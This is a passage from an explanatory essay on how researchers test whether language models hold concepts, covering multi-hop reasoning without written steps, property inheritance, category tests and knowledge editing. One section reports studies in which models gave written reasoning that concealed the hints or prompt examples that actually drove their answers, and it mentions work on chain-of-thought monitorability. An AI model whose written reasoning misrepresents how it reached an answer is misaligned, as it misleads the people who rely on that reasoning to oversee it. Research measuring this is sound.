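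A PLURALITY user can also pass. After the 40/35/25 vote, this user is certain that "Adams has a majority" is true and that "Adams does not have a majority" is false, so a trader who bets only on these two statements can't make a profit. The trader can profit by also betting on "more than half of the voters chose Adams", to which the PLURALITY user gives a probability of 0, but only by assuming that "majority" means more than half. If the trader assumed that it means the largest share, a MAJORITY user would lose money instead.

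## Telling a missing concept from a failure to combine facts

A model that answers $10,000 to the Fenwick question may have treated Adams's 40% as a majority. Or it may have correctly treated 40% as less than a majority but failed to infer a runoff, a second election day and a doubled wage bill. Only the first error involves the concept MAJORITY. To tell these errors apart, a tester has to know how well the model combines steps in general, which varies greatly between models and questions.

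### Chains and matched controls

A chain applies one relation after another. In an example from Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, so Barack's wife was born in 1964. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, treat each relation $r_i$ as a function and write a chain of $k$ steps as

$$e_k = r_{k-1}(\dots r_1(r_0(e_0))\dots).$$

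Here $e_0$ is what the question names (Barack), $e_k$ is the answer (1964), and everything between them is an unstated intermediate (Michelle). Researchers call each step a hop, so this is a two-hop question.

Long chains often fail even when each step is reliable. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes five steps with probability

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77.$$

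A score of 77% on five-step questions about majorities is therefore no evidence of a problem with MAJORITY.

A matched control isolates the concept step by stating its result outright. For Fenwick, the tester adds the sentence "No candidate wins a majority in the first round" and leaves the rest alone. Suppose a model gets 81% of the controls right and 60% of the full questions. If the steps are independent, the full score is the control score multiplied by the success rate on the missing step, which must then be

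$$\frac{0.60}{0.81} \approx 0.74.$$

Four steps at 95% each would give 0.81, so this model does as well as expected on everything except the majority step. But the estimate is rough. With 100 questions of each kind, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.60 to 0.88, and narrowing it to 0.70 to 0.78 takes about 1,000 of each.

A bigger problem than sample size is that the control removes the concept but also makes the chain one step shorter, so a model may fail the original question because of its length. An informal experiment with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, shows how misleading this can be. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) asked a question that starts from Einstein's birth city. The model had to identify the longest river through that city, the last capital downstream on the river, the inventor whose name is on that capital's airport, and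 the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. It had to answer at once, without writing any steps. Subramani then stated the early steps one at a time.

| The question starts from | Accuracy | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 20 |
| Ulm | 62% | 50 |
| The Danube | 70% | 50 |
| Belgrade | 100% | 20 |

By the same division as before, the success rate on the step from Einstein to Ulm is 0.20/0.62, or about 0.32. But it is very hard to believe that a model this capable doesn't know where Einstein was born. More likely, the extra step made the chain longer than the model could reliably manage in one go. (This is a single chain sampled many times, so the exact figures don't matter much.)

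The simpler way to deal with this is to ask about the step by itself: "Adams got 40% of the votes, Baker 35% and Cole 25%. Did Adams win a majority?" The tester can also replace "a majority" with "more than half", as in the previous section, which keeps the chain at full length. If that raises the score from 60% to about 77%, which is what five reliable steps would give, the model had trouble with "majority". If the score stays near 60%, the model has trouble comparing the votes with a half or carrying the result forward.

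### Knowing the facts but failing to combine them

The multiplication is also valid only if a step is as reliable inside a chain as it is alone. Research since the early 2020s has shown that it often isn't. Ofir Press and colleagues measured how often a model could answer every component question and still get the combined question wrong, and they named this rate the compositionality gap. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap persisted in models with up to 175 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts).

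Liu and colleagues asked two older models, GPT-J-6B (2021) and Llama 3 8B (2024), multi-hop questions and also asked about each component fact separately. The gap can be calculated from their data. The table shows how often the models answered the combined question correctly when they had answered every component question correctly.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
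| GPT-J-6B | 44% | 27% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 41% | 41% |

If answering the component questions were enough to answer the combined question, every figure would be close to 100%. In the same counts, GPT-J had at least one component wrong in about 66% of the combined questions it got wrong, and Llama 3 in about 42%, so most of Llama 3's failures were failures to combine facts it had. The counts leave out questions that a model got right despite getting a component wrong. Those would have been interesting, because the model must have reached the answer some other way.

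In 2024, researchers began looking inside models for the unstated intermediate answer. Sohee Yang and colleagues used prompts such as "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the intermediate answer is Stevie Wonder. They found good evidence that models identified the singer internally, but weaker evidence that the models then used the singer to find his mother. Venuto and Venuto add that evidence of the first step grew stronger with model size, while the second step hardly improved.

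Eden Biran and colleagues proposed a reason in *Hopping Too Late*, also from 2024. They found that models worked out the intermediate in early layers and took the second step later. By the time a model has identified Stevie Wonder, it may already have passed the layers that could supply his mother's name. To test this, they copied the internal vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model another chance to take the second step. The models then correctly answered up to 66% of the questions they had previously got wrong. In those cases, the models had the facts but too few layers left to combine them.

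These models are from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date. The distinction between a model that lacks a fact and one that reaches the intermediate result too late to use it is still useful.

### Shortcuts

A model can also answer correctly without using the intermediate answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues ask models to complete a sentence about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to work out that she was born in 1984, the year of the Los Angeles Games. But it could answer "United States" without using 1984 at all, either because that phrase often appears near Johansson's name or because it is a common answer to questions about countries.

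To prevent this, Yang and colleagues removed every question whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training text. They also removed questions that models could get right by guessing. Among the remaining questions whose component facts they knew, the best models at the time still answered 80% correctly when the intermediate was a country, but 5% when it was a year, as in the Johansson example. So a model's success at combining facts depends on the type of intermediate. A tester who wants to know whether a model fails because it lacks the concept MAJORITY can't use its success rate on chains through countries as a baseline.

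Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, reduced shortcuts by combining facts that rarely occur together. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. He died at 86, and element 86 is radon, but few people have had reason to mention Tesla's age and radon together. Greenblatt also chose question types with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score under 5%. The questions avoid familiar descriptions like "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson, so that a question about the 17th president's birthday takes only one step.

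Question writers can check for shortcuts. The quality checks for *Omanic* (2026), a set of multi-hop questions, include breaking each question into steps and trying to answer it from the last part or from general knowledge alone. For Fenwick, a tester could delete the vote shares and ask the model for its best guess at the total. If it still answers $20,000, we can't use the same answer on the full question to judge whether it represents MAJORITY.

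The strictest precaution is to invent the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) further trained models such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on made-up facts, so the models could not have memorized any combination of them. Without writing out the steps, the models could not combine two made-up facts, but they could sometimes combine a made-up fact with a real one. For example, a model might learn Kevin's favourite programming language from this training and combine that with something it already knew about the language.

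Invented facts therefore remove shortcuts, but a model may fail on them because it learned them in an unusual way. Such a failure would be weak evidence about what the model can do with concepts from its original training.

### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Three studies from 2026 trained small models from scratch to find out why models fail to combine facts. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model on a large set of facts made of arbitrary symbols. The model saw every fact on its own, but only some of them, the "practised" facts, also appeared in two-step examples. On new combinations, it eventually succeeded whenever the second fact was practised, even if the first was not. It almost always failed when the second fact was unpractised, although it had fully learned that fact by itself.

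Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what the upper layers learn. When the model recalls a single fact, such as the year of Michelle's birth, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to turn it into output. In a two-step question, the lower layers find Michelle, so the upper layers have to find the year. They learn to do this only for facts that appeared as second steps in training. Zhang and colleagues showed that a linear formula could predict the final layer's vector from the fifth layer's almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-step questions, so the upper layers were evidently doing more computation for the two-step questions.

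Zhang and colleagues therefore built a looped model, which runs the same layers twice, so the layers that retrieve the first fact are available again to retrieve the second. It succeeded on all the kinds of combination that had previously failed.

Venuto and Venuto kept the standard architecture and changed the training text. They showed the model each single fact in an additional form, in which a placeholder symbol moved the fact to the position of a second step. Accuracy on combinations of unpractised facts rose from near zero to perfect. This worked only if practised facts also appeared in the new form and the training still included two-step examples. The failure is therefore not a fixed limit of the standard architecture, at least in a world of 200 symbols and 20 relations.

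Karmim and colleagues studied the same problem in English. They invented 100,000 people, each with one friend, one enemy and attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. GPT-2-sized models learned these biographies well enough to answer 97% of single-fact questions. They answered almost no two-step questions correctly, although the expected rate would be about 94% if the steps were independent.

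Karmim and colleagues then added text that combined facts about some of the people, in nine mixtures of formats. The best mixture raised two-step accuracy for people in that group to 0.76, on questions that had not appeared in the question-and-answer training. For people outside the group, two-step accuracy stayed at 0.01 or 0.02 in every condition, and three-step accuracy was just as low for everyone. They conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts. That seems right, since a model that had learned to combine facts in general should have improved somewhat on people outside the group or on three-step questions. Even for people in the group, the model may have answered some two-step questions by recalling combined facts from the added text.

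All of this fits the earlier result with made-up facts. In the example about Kevin, the made-up fact comes first, and the second step is about a well-known programming language, which probably appeared in many contexts in the original training text.

These results also make the distinction between a missing concept and a failure to combine facts less clear-cut. Suppose a model can correctly answer whether Adams has a majority but can never use that answer as a step towards another conclusion. On an inferential account, a concept is something a thinker can reuse across many thoughts, so this model lacks part of the concept MAJORITY. If the model fails this way with every concept, it is reasonable to attribute the failure to its ability to combine steps. If it fails with MAJORITY but not with other concepts in chains of the same length, it has only part of that concept.

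### The order of the steps inside a model

So far, the model appears to find the intermediate first and then the answer. Liu and colleagues tested whether this holds for longer chains. They took a vector from one layer of GPT-J or Llama 3 as the model processed a question, inserted it into a separate prompt with a blank, and let the model continue the text. They counted an intermediate or the answer as readable at that layer if the continuation named it.

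With two-hop questions, the intermediate became readable before the answer, as expected. With four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer became readable at the question's last word around layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate became readable at the name of the starting point, around layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They propose that early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, sometimes including the answer, and that later layers select the facts the question needs. The early recall influenced the answers of weaker models more than those of stronger ones.

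The models may still have reasoned through the intermediates, because an answer that can be read at layer 4 was not necessarily settled there. But given these results, a tester can't assume that intermediates will appear in order from layer to layer when a model does reason through them, or that a model lacks an intermediate that appears late. Researchers can test whether a model uses a particular intermediate by replacing it and checking whether the answer changes, as a later section describes.

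Both models are old and small. The inversion did not appear on two-hop questions, which are the kind most earlier studies had tested. Nobody appears to have run the same test on a leading model of 2026.

### From small models to leading ones

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained much larger models than the three studies of invented facts, with up to 8 billion parameters and mostly on a trillion tokens of ordinary text. The test prompt contained all the facts needed. It gave the birth years of three people, said that each of three others was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of these others. Almost every model scored within five points of the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years, although all of them could repeat a directly stated birth year at least 99% of the time.

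The exception was the 8-billion-parameter Transformers (the standard design for language models), which scored about 50%. If a model guesses whenever it fails to combine the facts, then a score of 50% means that it combined them about a quarter of the time:

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.50.$$

Even this advantage mostly disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. These were base models, not yet trained to be assistants. Allen-Zhu expects that larger ones may well learn the skill.

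The leading models have learned to combine some facts without writing out steps. Greenblatt reported in January 2026 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions this way, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4, from 2023. Gemini's figures are less certain than the others because it has no setting that turns its reasoning off. Greenblatt instead began its reply for it and counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. In a test closer to Allen-Zhu's, Greenblatt put tables of all the necessary facts in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 then answered all the two- and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions, provided that the prompt repeated the tables and the question.

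By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could handle roughly four or five hops when some of the facts were fairly obscure, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a rough estimate because Subramani's test had only 24 prompts. Subramani suspects that the improvement comes from looping, which lets Astra retrieve facts from the same layers more than once. That explanation would fit Zhang and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes better reasoning without written steps to some changes in architecture and to lower perplexity, which means better prediction of ordinary text.

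So we can't assume that current models share the near-zero scores of small ones. The studies of training may still apply to facts that the training text doesn't combine with others. Success with Tesla and the chemical elements doesn't conflict with Karmim and colleagues' claim about people whom the training text never discusses in combination with others, because Tesla and the elements appear in many contexts. Developers don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't check how often a given fact appeared as a second step. Failures to combine facts are most likely with obscure facts and rare technical concepts. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52% when the facts were better known.

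### Testing with and without written steps

If the model writes "No candidate has a majority, so there will be a runoff", it can read that sentence back and then only has to work out what follows from a runoff. Writing the steps down removes much of the difficulty of combining facts. Yang and colleagues found a large gap between answers with and without written steps, and the models that could not, without writing, combine two made-up facts did well once they wrote the steps down. Small errors still accumulate, as in the calculation with five steps at 95%.

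Extra tokens before the answer can help even when they are irrelevant to the question. When Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. The numbers contain no facts about Tesla or radon, so the model must already have had the facts for the additional questions it answered correctly, but been unable to combine them without the extra tokens.

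Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, while they did this kind of silent work. One task was to add the atomic numbers of two elements, such as tungsten (74) and carbon (6), with a row of dots between the question and the answer. They applied the model's final output step to the vectors at every layer to see which number each vector made most likely. When a model answered correctly, the first value appeared over the early dots, the second over later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both values still appeared but the sum did not.

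This is the clearest evidence available that particular wrong answers came from a failure to combine facts. It depends on the intermediate results being single numbers that are easy to recognise. MAJORITY has no equally recognisable label, so finding out whether a model had judged that Adams lacked a majority would take more work.

Brauer and colleagues also compared silent and written work on a system of equations. When the model worked silently, with dots in place of written steps, the intermediate values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as when it answered immediately. When it wrote out the steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The model therefore computes the answer differently in the two cases, and a model could use a concept correctly in one but not the other.

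However, written steps may not reflect how the model got its answer. Brauer and colleagues review several studies of this problem. In one, researchers arranged the examples in a prompt to push a model towards a particular answer, and the model gave a plausible argument for that answer without mentioning the examples. In another, reasoning models used hints that researchers had put in the prompt, but their written steps often acknowledged this less than 20% of the time. A model might likewise reach $20,000 because three-way races usually end in a runoff, but write steps that compare 40% with a half.

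This is less of a worry when the model fails a long chain silently but solves it in writing, because then the writing contributed something. But the best models can now answer two- or three-step questions silently, so what they write may not affect the answer. A tester can check by changing a written step to "Adams has a majority" and letting the model continue from there. If the total stays at $20,000, that step did not affect the answer.

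Writing out the reasoning raises a further problem for testing concepts. A model that begins "A majority means more than half" has recalled a definition and can apply it like any other rule in the prompt. This is a good way to solve the problem, and people do it too. But an inferential probe is supposed to depend on an inference and not on a stored definition, and here the answer depends mostly on the definition. The silent version stops the model from writing down a definition and following it, though the model may still use one internally.

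If a model answers $20,000 in writing and $10,000 silently, the matched control helps explain the difference, but the tester has to run it silently too. If the model still answers $10,000 when the prompt states that nobody has a majority, it is failing somewhere after the majority step. If it answers $20,000, it has trouble reaching or using the judgment about the majority, and the version with "more than half" can show whether the word "majority" is the cause.

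## Tests based on categories and inherited properties

Suppose a tester tells a model that birds are daxable and asks whether sparrows are daxable. "Daxable" is an invented word, so the answer can't have appeared in the model's training data. To answer yes, the model has to supply the missing premise that sparrows are birds. Psychologists use the term "property inheritance" for this inference from a fact about a category to the same fact about its members. It suits a test of concepts because it needs only one stored fact, which almost every model has learned, so a failure is less likely to come from the length of the chain of inference.

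The test would be much weaker with a real property, because a model can output the memorized fact that sparrows have feathers without using the concept BIRD.

An invented property doesn't rule out every shortcut. A model that always answered yes would pass, so the tester also has to ask about things that are not birds. Chairs are a poor choice, because a model could answer correctly about both sparrows and chairs using only how much each resembles a typical bird. Penguins and bats are more useful, because a model that relies on category should answer yes for penguins and no for bats, while one that relies on resemblance might do the opposite.

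### Wugs and daxes

*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022), an early test of this kind, used invented animals and real properties. It compared the probability that 22 models gave to "can fly" after "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug" with the probability after the same words with "penguin" in place of "robin". A model passes if the first probability is higher, so guessing scores 50%.

The models averaged 69%, slightly better than the 67% they scored on sentences about the real animals. This is suspicious, because a model that doesn't associate flying with robins more than with penguins has no basis for answering correctly about the wug. On the pairs where models were wrong about the real animals, they were still right about the wug 41% of the time. Perhaps having "robin" and "fly" in the same passage was enough to produce the right answer.

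Misra and colleagues therefore added a second invented animal. For example, if a wug is a robin and a dax is a penguin, the correct conclusion is that the wug can fly, and the incorrect one is that the dax can fly. Both versions mention robins and penguins. Accuracy fell to 59% when the irrelevant sentence came first and to 47% when it came between the relevant sentence and the conclusion. GPT-J, the largest model in the main study, scored 26 points below chance in the second arrangement, apparently because it assigned the property to whichever animal was mentioned last.

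These results are dated, since GPT-J has only 6 billion parameters and the models saw no worked examples. *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* (Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald, 2024) gave 12 models, most of them newer, up to six examples. Many then did about as well on the invented animals as on the real ones.

But examples can introduce their own shortcut. If the first animal is the right answer in every example, a model can learn to pick the first animal. The 2024 study checked for this by sometimes making the last animal correct in the test question. When the question was "Which one of them has a flat tail?", several models relied on position and did worse than chance when the correct animal's position differed from the examples. Models trained to follow instructions were more robust, though one of them, OLMo-7B-Instruct, favoured the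 first animal even when the last was correct in every example.

Researchers still use COMPS. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained small models on transcripts of speech recorded in the homes of 20 young children. The best models trained on all the transcripts, about 2.8 million tokens, scored 67% on grammar but only about 50% on COMPS. The models may have been unable to do property inheritance, or the transcripts may not have included the facts being tested, such as which animals have flat tails.

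### Category membership or resemblance

In a 1998 study by Steven Sloman, people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds. Sloman concluded that people may be judging similarity instead of consulting a stored hierarchy. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) tested whether language models rely on similarity when they make such inferences.

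The test used 44 categories, such as BIRD and VEHICLE, and paired each with its members and an equal number of non-members. Half of the non-members were chosen to be as similar to the category as possible, and the other half to be as dissimilar as possible. One measure of similarity came from the contexts in which words appear, and the other from people's judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. On the second measure, bees (0.92) are more similar to birds than penguins are (0.82), while cabinets score 0.08. Four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters answered the "daxable" question about 4,032 pairs.

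The models answered according to category membership 79% to 90% of the time. When the premise and the question were about different properties, they correctly answered no 83% to 98% of the time. For example, the premise might be that birds are daxable and the question whether robins have feps.

The probability of "yes" also rose with similarity, with a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.68 when similarity was measured from people's judgments and 0.26 to 0.42 when it was measured from word contexts. These correlations probably overstate the influence of similarity, because members of a category also tend to be more similar to it than non-members are. Among both members and non-members, "yes" was more probable for the similar ones. But its average probability was mostly above one half even for dissimilar members, and it seldom rose above one half for non-members, even similar ones. So membership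 largely determined whether the models favored "yes" or "no", and similarity affected how probable that answer was.

Rodriguez and colleagues then searched the models' activations for a representation of whether one thing is a kind of another. They used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions in a model's activations to copy from one prompt into another. For example, the answer to a question about birds and orchids is no. If the copied directions represent category membership, copying them from a question about toys and dolls should change the model's answer to yes. The table shows how often the copying produced the predicted answer, with similarity measured from people's judgments. The hard pairs are members that are unlike their category and non-members that are like it.

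| Model | Correct without copying | Predicted answer after copying, all pairs | Predicted answer after copying, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 83% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 85% | 67% |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that membership and similarity are entangled in the models' representations. However, the drop was only 3 to 5 points with the measure from word contexts. Part of the drop may also just repeat the behavioural result. A model that already answered wrongly about penguins may do so after the copying, regardless of what information the copied directions contain.

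### Whether every bird must inherit

A model that says penguins aren't daxable may not be making a mistake. "Birds are daxable" is a generic, a generalisation that can be true despite exceptions, like "birds fly". Someone who hears it could reasonably doubt that it applies to penguins, so some of the answers counted as errors in that study may show good judgment. A tester who wants every member of the category to inherit the property should write "all birds are daxable".

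This works only if the model distinguishes the two sentences. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models on 20 patterns of reasoning with generics. In one pattern, birds fly, penguins don't, and Tweety is a penguin, so it is reasonable to conclude that Tweety doesn't fly. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, did best, with 97% correct on the patterns experts agree about. Replacing real kinds with invented ones such as "zarpies" made little difference to the models' answers.

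The models did much worse when the question was whether a conclusion *deductively* follows. From "cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", it doesn't strictly follow that Chuck is cute, because Chuck may be an exception. The models answered yes to questions of this form about 75% of the time on average, and about as often when the premise was "all cats are cute", which makes the inference valid. Kirkpatrick and Sterken suggest that models may treat generics as universal statements, but some models may just tend to answer yes.

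Written reasoning often lowered accuracy. Among models that scored above 75% without it, accuracy fell by 11 points on average, partly because they treated exceptions as counterexamples to general statements such as "birds are daxable".

An extra premise can also weaken an inference without contradicting anything. People who hear that crows and peacocks have some property may be fairly confident that all birds have it, but less confident if they hear that rabbits have it too. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 matched most human patterns of reasoning about shared properties, but not this one.

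### Categories that nobody states

A tester can't control what a model has already read about real animals, such as sparrows and other birds. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Latent Taxonomies* by inventing both the category members and their properties. They tested induction from one member of a category to another, which is closely related to property inheritance.

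Eight invented things form two groups of four, and each group consists of two pairs. All eight things share two properties, the members of each group share two more, and the members of each pair share another two. Each thing therefore shares six properties with its partner, four with each thing in the other pair of its group, and two with each thing in the other group. The models were given only sentences about one thing and one property, such as "bisder gruffles deakly", in 30 phrasings. No sentence named a category or said that two things belonged together.

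Sobotka and colleagues mixed these sentences into the ordinary training text of partly trained models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. For 5,000 training steps, the sentences made up roughly 2% to 4% of the tokens. One of the eight things also had a probe property $P$, which never appeared with its partner $E$. Each of the other six had its own control property $C_i$, which never appeared with $E$ either. If the models had learned the categories, they should have expected $E$ to have $P$ more than any of the control properties. The measure of this is

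$$\frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{f \in F} \left( \log p(P \mid f(E)) - \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{C_i \in C} \log p(C_i \mid f(E)) \right),$$

where $C$ is the set of six control properties, $F$ is a set of 12 sentence frames, most of them new to the model, and $f(E)$ is a frame with the name of $E$ filled in. If a model gives $P$ a probability of 0.02 in every frame and each control property 0.005, the score is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. A model that has learned nothing about the categories should score about 0.

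The score rose during training and stayed positive for as long as the sentences continued. It disappeared when Sobotka and colleagues left out the shared properties, so it must have come from the pattern of sharing. They also grouped the eight names by how similar their activations were in one model, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 1B. The resulting tree matched the true one exactly after training, but not before. Their clustering method always builds a tree of this shape, but the eight names can be placed in it in 315 ways, so an exact match is unlikely to be luck.

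Models that had first been trained on more ordinary text learned the categories better. Larger models, given the same invented sentences, learned the categories less well. They memorised the individual facts faster, so grouping the things may have helped them less. Developers normally give larger models more data, so this doesn't imply that the leading models are bad at induction. After training on the invented sentences stopped, both the facts and the induction faded within a few hundred steps.

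Examples in the prompt could also override the grouping a model had learned in training. Sobotka and colleagues trained two 1-billion-parameter models on one grouping, then gave them prompts whose examples implied a different one. With enough examples, the models extended new properties according to the prompt's grouping. A tester who puts many examples in a prompt may therefore be measuring categories that the examples created.

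The study can't show whether models use categories or similarity because, by design, partners belong to the same category and also have exactly the same shared properties. Separating the two would require an invented item that belongs to one category but has more in common with another.

### Consistency across a hierarchy

A penguin is a bird and a bird is an animal, so a model's judgments about all three should be consistent. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) includes experiments on this consistency that first appeared in 2021. They used RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, so the results are also dated. Porada trained the model to distinguish events described in Wikipedia, such as a passenger riding a bus, from random combinations, such as a bus riding a bus. The trained model could rate a person breathing as plausible and a dentist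 breathing as implausible. It also rated a chef knitting clothing as very plausible but a worker knitting a shirt as implausible.

As we move up from "a penguin flies" to "a bird flies" and "an animal flies", plausibility should rise to a peak and then fall, so most levels should score between their two neighbours. Porada took three successive levels at a time and counted how often the middle one scored higher or lower than both of its neighbours. This happened slightly more than half the time. It would happen two-thirds of the time with three numbers in random order, so the ratings were only a little more orderly than chance. Giving RoBERTa the hierarchy as additional input didn't help.

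Porada's other correction, ConceptMax, scores an event at every level from the specific to the general and keeps the highest score, so "a dentist breathes" scores at least as high as "a person breathes". Averaged across two sets of human judgments, the probability of ranking a plausible event above an implausible one rose from 0.66 to 0.70, and the peaks and dips disappeared.

The consistency is less impressive than it looks, because ConceptMax guarantees it without giving RoBERTa better concepts. A more general concept has fewer levels above it, so its score can never be higher than a more specific concept's. For the same reason, ConceptMax can never rate "a penguin flies" below "a bird flies". It would also get wrong an exception that Porada mentions, that a person can give birth but a man can't.

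In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) tested consistency in more recent models. The models read a description of a scene and answered a question about, say, a dog, then answered it again with "canine", "mammal" and "animal" in place of "dog". Each version came with four similar questions about things outside the dog's categories, and the model had to get all five right. A model that guessed would do this once in 32 attempts. On the strictest measure, a model had to get all five right for every word from "dog" to "animal".

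Qin and colleagues compared seven text-only models with versions that developers had trained further on images. In six of the seven pairs, the version trained on images did better, even though the test contained only text. But in most pairs, both versions did about equally well on direct questions such as whether a cat is an animal, and their internal organisation of concepts was almost the same. Qin and colleagues conclude that training on images improved the models' use of their knowledge about categories, not the knowledge itself. A model may therefore score low on an inheritance test even if it has learned that sparrows are birds.

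### Naming a thing from its description

In a reverse-dictionary test, the model reads a description and has to supply the word. "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" should both produce "moon". In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B example descriptions paired with their words, then a new description. It produced exactly the right word 80% of the time after one example and 89% after 24.

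The researchers also tried to mislead the model by pairing a description with a meaningless label, such as a capital letter, and then asking about the same description. When this was the only example, the model repeated the label. As they added correctly labeled descriptions of other things, it gave the right word more often. This suggests that the model was working out the task from the examples and not just copying the closest match.

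Llama's internal pattern of similarities among concepts became stable after about 24 examples, regardless of which examples the prompt contained. Other models with patterns closer to Llama's tended to do better on language and reasoning tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But a larger and better-trained model would probably have both a closer pattern and higher scores, so the correlation doesn't show that the pattern causes the better performance.

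A reverse-dictionary test can show that a model maps different descriptions to the same concept, which is part of knowing when the concept applies. It doesn't test whether the model knows what follows from the concept. A model that names the haiku from its description might still accept a 5-8-5 poem as one. The test is also not a multi-step probe, because the concept is the answer. A tester could make it multi-step by adding property inheritance, for example by telling the model that mammals are daxable and asking whether the animal that guards houses and barks at strangers is daxable.

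### Unit tests for concepts

Programmers use unit tests to check that each part of a program works. Lovering and Pavlick's *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) applies the same idea to concepts, with tests based on conditions that Jerry Fodor set out in 1998. The study tested image classifiers rather than language models, so it is mainly of interest for its method. The pictures showed ovals, rectangles or polygons in one of three layouts, with clean or fuzzy edges. Each of the 18 combinations had an invented name, such as "dax" for a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges.

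The test of grounding checked whether changing one of these features changed the name the system gave. The systems were right about 98% of the time. For the test of types, Lovering and Pavlick trained a linear probe to recognise a feature such as "horizontal" in some combinations and tested it on others. The probe was still right about 75% of the time in the hardest condition. For the test of modularity, they removed the information about layout from the activations, and the information about shape and edges largely remained.

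All the systems failed the test of causality. After the tool removed information about layout, the systems should no longer have been able to tell a dax from a picture that differed only in layout, but they still could, far more often than chance. The systems may also have represented each whole combination of features separately and used that to choose a name. Or the tool may have left some information about layout behind, since it removed only one direction from the activations at a time. Removing more directions made the systems worse at every feature, so Lovering and Pavlick could not rule out the second explanation.

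On an inferential account, the test of causality matters most, because a linear probe can find information that a system never uses.

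## Changing one fact and following its consequences

A tester can check whether a model uses a piece of information by changing that information and seeing which answers change. Suppose researchers train a model to accept that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then ask it how much a bakery spends each year on oven maintenance. The question doesn't mention temperature, but hotter ovens wear out sooner, so a model that accepts the false fact and reasons from it should give a higher figure than it did before the training.

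A model's answer about true facts could always be repeated from text it has read. But ordinary text doesn't say what bakeries would spend if cakes needed 450°F, so the higher estimate can't have come from knowledge of the real world. It could still have come from the material the researchers used to implant the fact, and a careful design has to account for that.

### Ripple effects

Knowledge editing methods change what a model treats as true without retraining it from scratch. Early tests mostly checked whether the model repeated the new fact. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues pointed out that changing one fact usually requires changing others. If a model learns that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, it should also conclude that Jack is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. They found that editing methods often changed the target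 fact without changing what followed from it. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

*TAXI* (2024), by Derek Powell and colleagues, tested edits that change an entity's category. If an edit turns a Labrador into a cat, for example, the model should also attribute a cat's properties to it, following the property inheritance described in the previous section. The edited models did better than chance but much worse than people. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) changed the definitions of concepts. The editing methods had some success in getting models to give the new definition, but they could also distort the models' information about the concept's instances.

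### Changing a belief or changing a concept

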